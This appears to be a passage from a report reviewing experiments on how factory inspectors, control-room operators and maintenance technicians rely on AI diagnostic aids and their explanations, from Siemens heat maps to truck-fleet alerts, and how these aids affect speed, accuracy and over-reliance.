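The drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 cells), people who saw it followed fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but worked no better than the suggestion alone, because people had to trace every step themselves. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none followed a wrong suggestion. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, as expected.

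These mazes were an unusually favourable case because every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly contained the error, whereas a heat map or a list of weights may not show it.

### Heat maps at a Siemens factory

The best industrial test comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to approve or reject 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, by looking at pictures. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. The results cover 48 workers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience.

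The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective cases that people caught and the share of sound cases that they passed.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
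| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Adding a heat map to the AI's score cut the factory workers' average balanced error rate from 11.4% to 3.7%. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without the heat map. The AI alone had a balanced error rate of 4.4%. Workers who saw only the score did considerably worse than that on average, while 73% of those who also saw heat maps did better.

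At Siemens, heat maps mostly reduced under-reliance. Workers with heat maps also caught more of the AI's errors, but this contributed little to the overall gain. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three sound boards. They also imply that the average worker with only the score wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 of the other 195 boards, compared with about three for the average worker with heat maps. On the five boards where the AI was wrong, workers with heat maps made, on average, only half an error fewer than workers with only the score.

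The radiologists' results are less reassuring, because with heat maps they followed more of the AI's correct predictions but also overruled fewer of its wrong ones. One likely reason is that people can tell whether a component is missing by looking at the marked spot, but looking isn't enough to interpret a faint shadow on a lung. Online workers with no experience of circuit boards gained almost as much from the heat maps as the factory staff did (6.3 points compared with 7.7), which also suggests that the maps worked mainly by showing people where to look.

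### A highlight in the wrong place

A highlight can mislead people even when the software's verdict is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the second of two experiments, 30 people recruited through a university had five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a tiny fracture. A simulated AI always gave its verdict before they decided. In half the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one.

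| Situation | Errors with the verdict only | Errors when boxes were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a real fault, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI reports a real fault, box on a sound bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses a fault, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| AI reports a fault in a sound tray, box on a sound bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| AI correctly passes a sound tray, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two rows show statistically reliable differences. When the box was in the wrong place, people checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong and often passed the tray. They searched the other bars for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. The AI had correctly reported a fault, but people rejected its diagnosis because the evidence for it looked false.

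Something similar could happen with a gearbox if the software correctly warns of a failing bearing but marks the wrong one. The technician might find the marked bearing sound and close the ticket. A highlight makes one place easy to check, but checking that place may not be enough to judge the diagnosis. It also doesn't help with faults the software never reported.

The boxes still cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were almost five times as common as misplaced ones. A plant would need to know how often its own software marks the wrong place, and how serious a missed fault would be, before it could expect the same benefit.

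### Accounts of the model's reasoning

There is much less evidence from machine maintenance than from visual inspection. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested a decision aid for condition-based maintenance, in which staff service a machine when its measured condition calls for it. Participants had to decide which of three states a hydraulic component was in (Rajabiyazdi, 2023). The researchers varied what the display showed about the machine-learning model behind the advice, to test whether participants could tell if the model's features and weights matched stated best practice.

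The disclosure did not significantly change how well people judged the component's state, how much they relied on or trusted the aid, their workload or their self-confidence. This fits the verification-cost argument, since a technician can know which sensor readings a model weights most heavily and still not know whether a valve is failing. But Rajabiyazdi's experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

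Explanations can also make people accept advice whether or not it is right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some online workers saw the words in a review that had most influenced the model, along with its answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, the highlighted words made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because highlighting improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, so they may have learned to distrust it.

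The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve.

People often want explanations that may not protect them from relying on wrong advice. Robatto Simard (2024) found that nine maintenance experts from mines in eastern Canada were willing to rely on failure predictions if they came with suitable explanations, preferably graphs covering all the data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), an experiment with 274 people, found that showing similar past cases seemed to make a model's predictions easier to understand, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice. None of the explanation styles tested improved reliance compared with advice alone.

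Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report a better result from a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. Telling people in advance which information an imperfect aid used made them follow it more and perform better. But following a usually correct aid more often will improve results even if people get no better at spotting its errors.

### What makes an explanation useful

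Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer an account of these mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that a faithful description of the model's reasoning usually doesn't. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where they judged that it did, the person and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three the pair did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

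However, Fok and Weld decided after the results were known which explanations allowed verification. Their table also lists heat maps for classifying images as not allowing it, although the Siemens heat maps helped workers check for defects. Whether people can verify an answer seems to depend on the task as well as the type of explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of such heat maps, found that they can help but quite often have no effect or even do harm.

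An explanation is most likely to help a maintenance technician if it points her to a quick check whose result would differ if the diagnosis were wrong. Looking for a missing capacitor meets both conditions. If the diagnosis is a worn gearbox, checking for high vibration may meet only the first, because it takes seconds but a loose mounting could also cause the vibration. The display could name a reading that distinguishes wear from a loose mounting, such as the vibration at the mounting bolts, and give the expected value for each fault. None of these experiments tested a display like this with maintenance technicians.

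Raw evidence can include signs against the diagnosis, which a list of the model's reasons may leave out. But it takes attention to use, and some of the Berlin students opened every necessary reading without noticing the conflict.

### Warnings about known errors

People check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they are told that it can make mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) showed this outside industry, in an experiment where people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received only general information, another also learned about possible system errors, and a third was told that it was responsible for the decision. Only the information about errors led people to check more thoroughly.

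People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation doesn't show that checking improved their choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing people data in a less condensed form, since a summary makes it easier to skip the details behind it.

The Berlin students had received a similar warning, and many of them still followed a wrong diagnosis. A technician who takes a general warning seriously has to check every diagnosis. A more specific warning, such as that the model confuses gear wear with loose mountings at low load, applies to only a few diagnoses and includes the alternative to test. The plant can write such warnings only if it records which diagnoses turned out to be wrong, and it has to update the warnings whenever the vendor changes the model.

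### Showing diagnoses to nuclear operators

Designers of nuclear control rooms have begun to combine all of this on one screen. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) argue that most work on AI diagnosis aims at accuracy and pays little attention to what the operator sees. Their display shows the most likely abnormal state and the number of the matching procedure. If the operator selects that state, the display lists other candidates with the model's confidence in each.

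The screen also shows how long the operator has before the plant trips (shuts down automatically). A plant diagram uses red, orange and yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A table beside it lists the conditions for entering the procedure and whether each currently holds. A notice appears if a sensor seems faulty. The operator can open the live values and trends behind any item.

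The table of entry conditions is probably the most useful part for catching a wrong diagnosis, because the operator can compare each condition with the plant's actual readings. The coloured diagram is closer to a list of feature weights, in that it shows which systems influenced the model but doesn't establish that the diagnosis is right. The sensor notice matters because, as Cho and Lee point out, these models are sensitive to faulty instruments and can behave unpredictably in situations that weren't in their training data. In either case, a high confidence score would give the operator little reason to trust the diagnosis.

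The design hides the alternatives until operators select the top diagnosis. This could work against its purpose, because operators see a single answer first and may never open the list.

Cho and Lee plan to test the display with operators in a plant simulator but have not yet done so. Earlier simulator work suggests that the benefit may depend on what the automation does. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that more transparent automation helped when it controlled individual components, but they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures.

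### Fluent prose

Language-model assistants can give a well-written reason for almost any diagnosis, which may make a wrong one harder to spot. In the third task of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. People, rather than a language model, wrote the explanations, each of which argued for the AI's answer in at most two sentences. The researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers too, and matched them in tone and length to those for the right ones.

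A well-written argument was therefore no sign that the AI's answer was right. People shown the arguments were no more accurate overall than those shown only a confidence score, and they were less accurate when the AI was wrong. Yet 63% of participants found the AI's help useful in a version that also included an argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low, compared with 45% of those who saw only the score. If maintenance technicians react the same way, their satisfaction with an assistant will be a poor measure of whether it helps them catch errors.

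Letting technicians ask follow-up questions may reduce the problem. Two of the five successful results in Fok and Weld's table came from experiments in which people could interact with the explanation instead of just reading it. A technician could ask the same model what she would see if the mounting were loose, then go and look, which would give her evidence that did not come from the model.

Fok and Weld note that a short extract from a trusted document can let a person verify a factual answer, such as the correct torque for a bolt. If the assistant shows the relevant line of the manual, a technician can easily catch an invented torque value. A diagnosis is harder to verify this way, because the manual may describe gear wear accurately even when the gearbox's actual problem is a loose mounting.

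## Control-room experiments on speed and accuracy

In a control room, the process keeps running while the operator diagnoses it, and one fault can set off alarms in several places. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. In the 10.7 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, the two operators on duty received 275 alarms, about one every 2.3 seconds. The UK's safety regulator blamed the accident partly on badly designed displays and poor ranking of the alarms.

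Even a few alarms can be hard to interpret, because they arrive one by one as the fault spreads. In the distillation unit that Adhitya and colleagues simulated, a failing pump sets off its first alarm after 24 seconds and its eighth after 253. An operator who responds before the full pattern appears, about four minutes in, has to diagnose the fault from only some of the alarms. Waiting doesn't always help, because a loss of hot oil and a fouled heater set off the same alarms in the same order. The operator has to check the oil flow to tell them apart.

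Operators often respond to an alarm by following a written procedure, so part of the diagnosis is choosing the right one. Someone who picks the wrong procedure can carry out every step correctly and still make things worse. The steps also change the readings, which makes it harder to check the original diagnosis. Operators work in crews, where one may watch the reactor while another goes out to a valve and a supervisor decides what comes first. A colleague may catch a wrong diagnosis, but the whole crew may also act on it.

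### Nuclear operators with an expert system

In spring 1991, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested how DISKET, a rule-based expert system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, changed the way nuclear operators diagnose faults. They compared diagnosis with and without DISKET in a full-scope simulator of a pressurised-water reactor.

Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden (1992), in *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour*, report that operators diagnosed disturbances better with DISKET, a rule-based expert system. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, which covers the same experiment, DISKET users followed a direct and narrow line of enquiry, while operators without it searched much more broadly and with less focus.

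A narrow search saves effort when the expert system has pointed to the right part of the plant, but the operator sees less of the evidence that could contradict a wrong diagnosis. The DISKET users lost little if they stopped checking only inessential readings, as students in one of the Berlin experiments did, but they became more dependent on DISKET being right if they also stopped checking readings that would have pointed to another fault.

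### Predicted alarms and quicker answers

Adhitya and colleagues tested Early Warning, an aid that predicts which alarms are about to go off and when, but doesn't name a fault. The participants were 61 chemical-engineering students, nearly all third- or fourth-year undergraduates. Each watched the distillation unit on two screens, one showing the current and recent values of 23 readings and the other showing the alarms. When something went wrong, they chose a cause from a list of eight faults and "none of the above". The right fault scored 1, and a wrong fault in the same part of the unit scored 0.5.

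Every student worked both with and without the predictions, in random order, and the results cover two faults each way.

| | With predicted alarms | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Average score | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Score of the 21 best students | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Score of the 20 weakest students | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Clicks per fault by the weakest students | 3.8 | 5.8 |

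Across all the students, the difference in time was statistically significant but the difference in score was not. The published intervals imply that the true effect on the score could range from a loss of about 0.16 to a gain of about 0.05. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement in accuracy unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the predictions made people less accurate.

All 19 predicted alarms went off, with an average of 28 seconds' notice. Students answered 20 seconds sooner, so they used most of that time to finish early instead of gathering more evidence.

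The weakest students seem to account for the whole fall in the average score. The published figures imply that the 20 students in the middle scored about 0.70 with the predictions and 0.69 without. With the predictions, the weakest students clicked on fewer readings, and 70% of their clicks went to the readings behind the alarms, up from 56% without. The predictions directed their attention to the relevant readings but didn't help them work out what those readings meant.

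This pattern could be chance, because Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups after seeing the scores and report no test of the weakest group's decline. The steady 0.94 among the best students is also weaker evidence than it seems. That group included only students who lost half a point or less over four faults, so its members had to score well in both conditions.

Most participants liked the aid, and 77% rated the predicted alarms as helpful. The researchers didn't measure workload, but almost half the students thought the displays gave them rather too much information.

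### Why a quicker diagnosis may be no better

Operators need time to notice a problem, and more time to collect enough evidence to settle on a cause. Early Warning shortened the wait for the first sign of trouble by showing students the same alarms earlier, but this does not help distinguish two faults that set off identical alarms. Adhitya and colleagues think students reached much the same diagnoses with or without the tool because the alarms were the same.

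DISKET could improve accuracy because it suggested a cause that the operator might not have considered. But software that names a cause may also lead people to stop looking sooner. This saves the same amount of time whether the cause is right or wrong, but when it is wrong, they miss the evidence that would have corrected them. A shorter diagnosis time therefore can't show whether an aid has reduced unnecessary searching or led operators to skip checks they needed to make.

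A plant can weigh faster diagnosis against lower accuracy by estimating how long each mistake delays recovery. Suppose an aid saves 20 seconds on each of 100 faults but causes five more wrong diagnoses. It saves 2,000 seconds, so it is worth having only if each extra mistake delays recovery by less than 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. In a process that takes an hour to restart after a wrong shutdown, the aid would lose more time than it saved.

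Adhitya and colleagues suggest letting participants act on their diagnoses and measuring how long the plant stays in an abnormal state. This single measure would reflect both speed and accuracy, because a quick but wrong diagnosis leaves the plant abnormal for longer.

### The chemical plant in Turin and Dublin

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by researchers at universities in Turin and Dublin. Participants had to bring a simulated formaldehyde plant back under control after a fault. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students, professors and others, and their average age was 25. They trained for 30–45 minutes and then faced three faults, with 15–18 minutes for each.

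The researchers divided them into four groups:

- paper procedures, with every alarm shown in white
- paper procedures, with alarms coloured by priority
- procedures on screen, with coloured alarms
- procedures on screen and coloured alarms, plus recommendations from an AI

The AI used a probabilistic model of the plant to identify the failure, sometimes before the first alarm, and to select the relevant steps. When a step needed an exact setting, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve, a second model, trained by trial and error on the simulated plant, calculated it. The display showed this setting if it fell within the range the first model recommended, and otherwise showed only the range.

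*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI group with the group that had only the screen procedures. The article reports 47 participants in total, but the two groups add up to 48.

| Measure | What it recorded | Result with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction and response time | Time to the first and last control actions | Shorter |
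| Recovery time | Time to clear the critical alarm | Shorter |
| Accuracy | How closely the person's setting matched the procedure manual | Better |
| Overall performance | Ranking by recovery time | Better |
| Consequence | Whether the plant stayed safe, shut down, overheated or let air into a tank | Nearly the same |

In this experiment, "accuracy" means setting a valve close to the value in the manual, and "overall performance" is another measure of speed. Nobody scored whether participants had identified the fault. So the experiment shows that participants with the AI acted sooner and followed the expected response more closely, but not that they diagnosed better. The plant ended up in much the same condition with or without the AI.

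One possible reason is that the AI helped least when the plant was in most danger. In the third scenario, a temperature controller failed, many alarms went off at once and the reactor could overheat. The recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to adjust it constantly while dealing with the alarms. The AI group was less accurate than in the earlier scenarios and reported a higher workload. Even correct recommendations aren't much use if they change faster than people can carry them out. Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating such adjustments or leaving them entirely to people.

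### Workload and awareness of the plant

Abbas and colleagues report that, across all three faults, the AI group found the work less demanding. They present the comparison as averages on a common scale, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance.

Physical measurements give some evidence that the AI reduced operators' mental effort. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, compared 21 people who used the AI with 20 who did not. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort. After adjusting for each person's pupil size before the first critical alarm, the researchers found that pupils were 5–9% smaller in the AI group, a statistically reliable difference. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ reliably.

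Smaller pupils don't necessarily mean that the AI made operators safer. Operators may be making less effort because the software has removed tedious searching, or because they have stopped thinking about the plant. Pupils also respond to light, and the AI group spent time looking at an extra panel on the screen.

Abbas and colleagues therefore also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and what it will do next. They report lower awareness with the AI in their results, but they state in their conclusion that awareness increased.

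The comparison is less reliable because the two groups were asked different questions. Amazu and colleagues asked participants without the AI which alarm needed checking first and why it had gone off. They asked the AI group what the recommendation was about and whether it was clear. A participant could know what the software had recommended without knowing what was wrong with the tank, or the other way round. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers would have had to ask both the same questions about the plant.

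### How people used the recommendations

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that many participants in the AI group preferred the screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the full procedure. Several didn't notice a recommendation straight away, and others skipped crucial steps in it.

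People who tried to follow the procedure and the AI's recommendation together sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then tended to abandon the AI. A shortened list of steps can seem to contradict the full procedure even when both lead to the same action. Marking the recommended steps within the procedure could reduce this problem by showing operators what the AI has left out.

Participants' ratings of how helpful the procedures were did not differ reliably between the AI and screen groups, or between the paper and screen groups when both had coloured alarms. But people whose alarms were all white gave much lower ratings, in every scenario, for the help they got in telling urgent alarms from minor ones. They also reacted more slowly than the other groups, opened more plant diagrams than they needed and sometimes followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical.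 If a plant's alarms aren't sensibly ranked, ranking them may be a better first step than buying an AI.

Ranking the alarms was still not enough during the third fault. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it alone. They might have managed it with more training or with a colleague to handle the minor alarms. Each participant worked alone apart from the supervisor's calls, so the experiment couldn't test how a crew would share the work.

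### Nuclear aids and the level of automation

Some nuclear studies have found gains in both speed and accuracy. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal plant state. The software cut errors and decision time by 25% each, raised decision accuracy by 18% and reduced mental workload. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* reports that quick suggestions of likely procedures made diagnosis easier and reduced errors.

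These aids give an operator a short list of likely procedures, which spares him from searching a large set and brings up options he might have missed. Early Warning made it no easier to choose among the faults. This difference probably explains the results.

In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a simulated steam-generator control task was automated. The levels called "consensual operation" and "high automation" gave the best combined results. Consensual operation usually means that the system acts once the operator agrees.

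This evidence supports automating much of routine control, but it doesn't settle how much a diagnostic aid should do. In a control task, the operator can see, and the automation can measure, whether the process is moving towards its target. With a diagnosis, it may take some time for the readings to make an error obvious. If the operator only has to agree, the benefit depends on whether they check the diagnosis first. The most automated aid tested in Berlin saved time partly because students checked less.

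Jamieson and Skraaning's study of licensed nuclear crews can't settle the question either, because the software guiding the crews never failed.

### Testing an aid only when it is right

The DISKET experiment and Jamieson and Skraaning's study both used working nuclear operators. The Early Warning, Turin and Dublin, and Hsieh experiments used mainly or only students. None of the results above shows what people did after the software diagnosed the wrong fault.

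The Turin and Dublin experiment rewarded unquestioning agreement. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as "ideally optimal" and used the gap between a participant's settings and the AI's as one measure of poor performance. A participant who copied every number without looking at the plant would have scored perfectly on that measure. Checking each number first would have taken time without improving the score. The experiment can show that people who followed good advice did well, but it can't distinguish a careful operator from an over-reliant one.

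Tests like this are still useful because they show how much an aid could help at best and expose practical problems, such as recommendations that people overlook or can't carry out in time. If an aid doesn't help even when it is always right, there is no reason to install it.

To estimate the aid's effect on safety, a plant also needs to know how often the aid is wrong and how well operators perform when it is. Suppose operators diagnose 70% of faults correctly on their own and 90% when the aid is right. If they get 30% right when the aid is wrong, the aid improves their average as long as it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If they get only 10% right, it has to be right more than three-quarters of the time. A test that uses only correct advice can't distinguish these cases, because operators score 90% in both.

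An aid that raises average diagnostic accuracy may still make the plant less safe. Suppose the aid is right on 95 of 100 faults, and operators diagnose 30% of the faults correctly when it is wrong. It adds 19 correct diagnoses on the first 95 faults and loses two on the other five. The two lost diagnoses outweigh the 19 gained if a mistake caused by wrong advice does more than 9.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one. This could happen if the aid fails mainly on rare faults that operators are also least prepared for.

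An aid's natural errors are far too rare to measure how people respond to wrong diagnoses. If 25 people each face three faults with an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, they will see about four wrong diagnoses in total. A control-room study could deliberately include a wrong diagnosis, as the Berlin group did, but with full crews and on a fault for which the usual readings contradict the aid. It should also include a fault that the aid fails to report. The researchers could then record how long the plant stayed in danger, as well as how soon someone pressed the first button.

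## Maintenance technicians: experiments and deployments

A maintenance technician can usually test a suggested diagnosis at the machine, but that only helps if she takes an active part in the search. In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians use an expert system to look for faults in an electromechanical device. The program chose each measurement, the technician took it and typed in the result, and this continued until the program named a fault. Woods had criticised this division of labour two years earlier, but without data on how people coped with it.

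The technicians had to do much more than fetch data. Some problems lay outside what the program covered, some instructions were too vague to follow literally, and technicians sometimes made mistakes and had to undo them. Successful technicians had their own idea of what might be wrong, used their knowledge of the device to judge whether the program's line of diagnosis still made sense, and stepped in when it didn't. Technicians tended to go further in the wrong direction when they only followed the program's instructions.

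The people who took an active part may have succeeded because they knew the device well, which makes it easier both to question the program and to find the fault. Either way, the program worked best for people who already understood the machine, which is a problem for a plant that buys such software to make up for a lack of experts. Sensors now supply many of the readings automatically, so technicians have fewer chances to enter a wrong one. But technicians who use a language-model assistant may still type in a description of the fault, and a vague or mistaken one can spoil every answer that follows.

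### Forty-five people and a faulty circuit

In *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested two kinds of aid on a simple repair. They built a circuit that imitated the door sensor of a computer-controlled machine tool. It had nine parts: a sensor, a battery, a switch, a light bulb and five cables. Four of the nine were faulty. Participants uncovered a part, tested it with a multimeter, replaced it if necessary and moved on to the next.

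Fifteen people used a fault tree, which took them through the parts in a fixed logical order. Another 15 used an "AI" aid that listed the parts with a probability of failure for each. The other 15 had no aid. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which a higher score means the work felt more demanding.

| | Fault tree | AI aid | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
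| Average time to finish | 477 seconds | 563 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Parts tested per person | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Good parts replaced per person | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Workload score | 6.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

People without an aid were the fastest. In the comparison of all three groups, only the time difference between the AI group and the unaided group was statistically reliable, although a direct comparison of the two aids also favoured the fault tree. The groups did not differ reliably in workload or in how many good parts they replaced.

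The AI aid contained no diagnostic model, so these results don't fairly measure what a good one could do. The researchers assigned its probabilities at random, except that anyone who followed them would find the last fault on the eighth test. The fault tree also took eight tests. With four faults among nine parts, testing the parts in random order takes eight tests on average, so neither aid gave people any real advantage over guessing. The unaided group beat that average, perhaps because they started with parts that often fail, such as the battery.

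The experiment does measure the time people lose by consulting an aid. The unaided group spent about 59 seconds per part, the fault-tree group about 58, and the AI group about 70. The researchers estimate that extra keystrokes took 2.65 seconds per test, which is only part of the difference, and reading the probabilities may have taken some of the rest. They calculate that showing two options at a time would have saved 8.4 seconds over the whole task and reduced memory load by 15%, but they did not test this.

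At 70 seconds per part, the AI group would have matched the unaided group's time if it had needed between five and six tests. A useful model could probably reduce the number of tests that far, since the minimum was four. On a large machine, where a single test can take an hour, a few seconds of extra reading would hardly matter.

The article concludes that a smart aid may reduce the number of tests, although both aided groups ran more tests than the unaided one. All the participants were college students with no experience in such repairs, and the researchers recruited the unaided group later. A technician who knows the machine would probably run the tests in a better order than these students did, so an aid would have to be more accurate to help her.

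### Alerts for a fleet of trucks

The fullest study of maintenance staff at work is *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024), which examines engine repairs in the US heavy-truck fleet of a company that makes and distributes consumer goods. Several hundred technicians decide which trucks to repair, and each typically looks after 30 to 60. On an ordinary day, a truck sends about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes. The technicians say false alarms are extremely common among the codes.

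In March 2020 the company bought software that turns these data into alerts. Each alert names a component at risk, such as a cylinder head, and is rated medium or high severity. The software uses only readings and codes that technicians could already see on their screens, but it finds the patterns so they don't have to search through thousands of numbers.

Technicians had already noticed some of these patterns. Harris and Yellen trained a model to work out when the software would have given a high-severity alert in the months before the company had it. In those weeks, the chance of a repair was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the week before. Once technicians had the software, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of an alert, which is large given that technicians repaired an engine in only 10.5% of truck-weeks (one truck observed for one week).

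Even so, technicians made a repair in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. Some may have missed or doubted the alert, but ignoring it was often reasonable. About 21% of breakdown weeks had a high-severity alert, compared with 2.3% of other weeks. Trucks broke down in fewer than 2% of weeks, so only about one alert in seven came in a week with a breakdown.

People at the company thought a breakdown cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000, including the disruption. At $5,000, a one-in-seven chance of a breakdown is an expected loss of about $700, close to the price of an average repair. The true risk was higher than one in seven, because some repairs will have prevented the breakdown that the alert predicted. Still, a technician facing an unusually expensive repair could sensibly wait. Whether technicians ignored the right alerts matters more than how many they ignored, as with any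 override.

Overall, there was no sign that the software helped. Technicians repaired engines in 10.8% of truck-weeks before it arrived and 10.5% afterwards, while breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant.

But the average cost of a work order had risen by $128 in the meantime, or about 21%, and depots had 12% more open work orders per truck. The pandemic had also made some parts hard to get. A technician with a better idea of the risk might therefore have repaired as many trucks as before, but for different reasons.

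### Separating beliefs from costs

To find out whether technicians had become better judges of risk, Harris and Yellen built a model of how they decide. In its simplest form, a technician repairs a truck when

perceived risk of breakdown > cost of repair / cost of breakdown

If a repair costs $500 and a breakdown costs $5,000, she repairs any truck she thinks has more than a 10% chance of breaking down. If the repair rises to $750, she waits until the chance is above 15%. So if she repairs fewer trucks, she may think they are safer, or she may see the same risk but face a higher repair price.

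The model separates these explanations by using information that should affect only one of them. A backlog at the depot makes a repair harder to fit in, but it doesn't change the state of an engine. If technicians at a busy depot repair fewer trucks than technicians at a quiet one, and the trucks have identical readings, the difference reflects how hard it is to fit repairs in. If two trucks at the same depot would cost the same to repair, but the one with a worrying temperature gets repaired more often, the difference reflects what technicians believe about risk. The prices of labour and parts come from the maintenance records.

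Harris and Yellen also had to fix the scale of these beliefs, so they assumed that technicians' estimates are right on average and that technicians see no risk in at least one condition. The full model also accounts for later weeks, because a repair now makes another one next week less likely.

They then compared the estimated beliefs with actual breakdowns, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen week in which a truck broke down than to a randomly chosen week in which a truck didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

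| Who or what estimated the risk | AUC |
|---|---|
| Technicians before the software | 0.598 |
| Technicians with the software | 0.704 |
| A machine-learning model using all the data | 0.779 |

With the software, technicians would rank about 70 out of 100 such pairs correctly, compared with about 60 before. This closes 59% of the gap between the technicians and the machine-learning model. The AUC measures only the ranking, so a technician could score well while greatly overestimating every truck's risk. Before the software, technicians overestimated the risk by at least ten percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks.

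### Savings from repairs nobody made

To estimate the dollar value of better judgement, Harris and Yellen simulated 500,000 truck-years with each set of beliefs, keeping repair costs at their earlier level. With the software, costs were $240 lower per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and $480 lower if it costs $10,000. The published range of $240–480 therefore reflects only uncertainty about the cost of a breakdown and does not include any statistical error.

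On the lower assumption, a technician who knew the true risk would have saved another $43, so the software delivered about 85% of the possible savings. A fleet of 700 trucks would save $168,000 to $336,000 a year, before the cost of the software.

The savings came entirely from lower repair costs. Using the $5,000 figure, repair costs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. In the simulation, the software's main value was in preventing repairs to trucks that could safely keep running, although managers had bought it to find trucks that were about to fail. A technician worried by an odd reading can leave the truck alone if no alert has appeared.

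Nearly four-fifths of truck breakdowns happened without a high-severity alert. But the published rates imply a breakdown risk of only about 1.4% in a week without one. If a breakdown costs $5,000, the expected loss is $70, far too little to justify a typical repair. Relying on the absence of an alert saves money here because a breakdown costs only about 7 to 14 times as much as a repair. The same habit could be disastrous for a turbine whose failure would cost a thousand times as much as an inspection.

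### How far a before-and-after comparison goes

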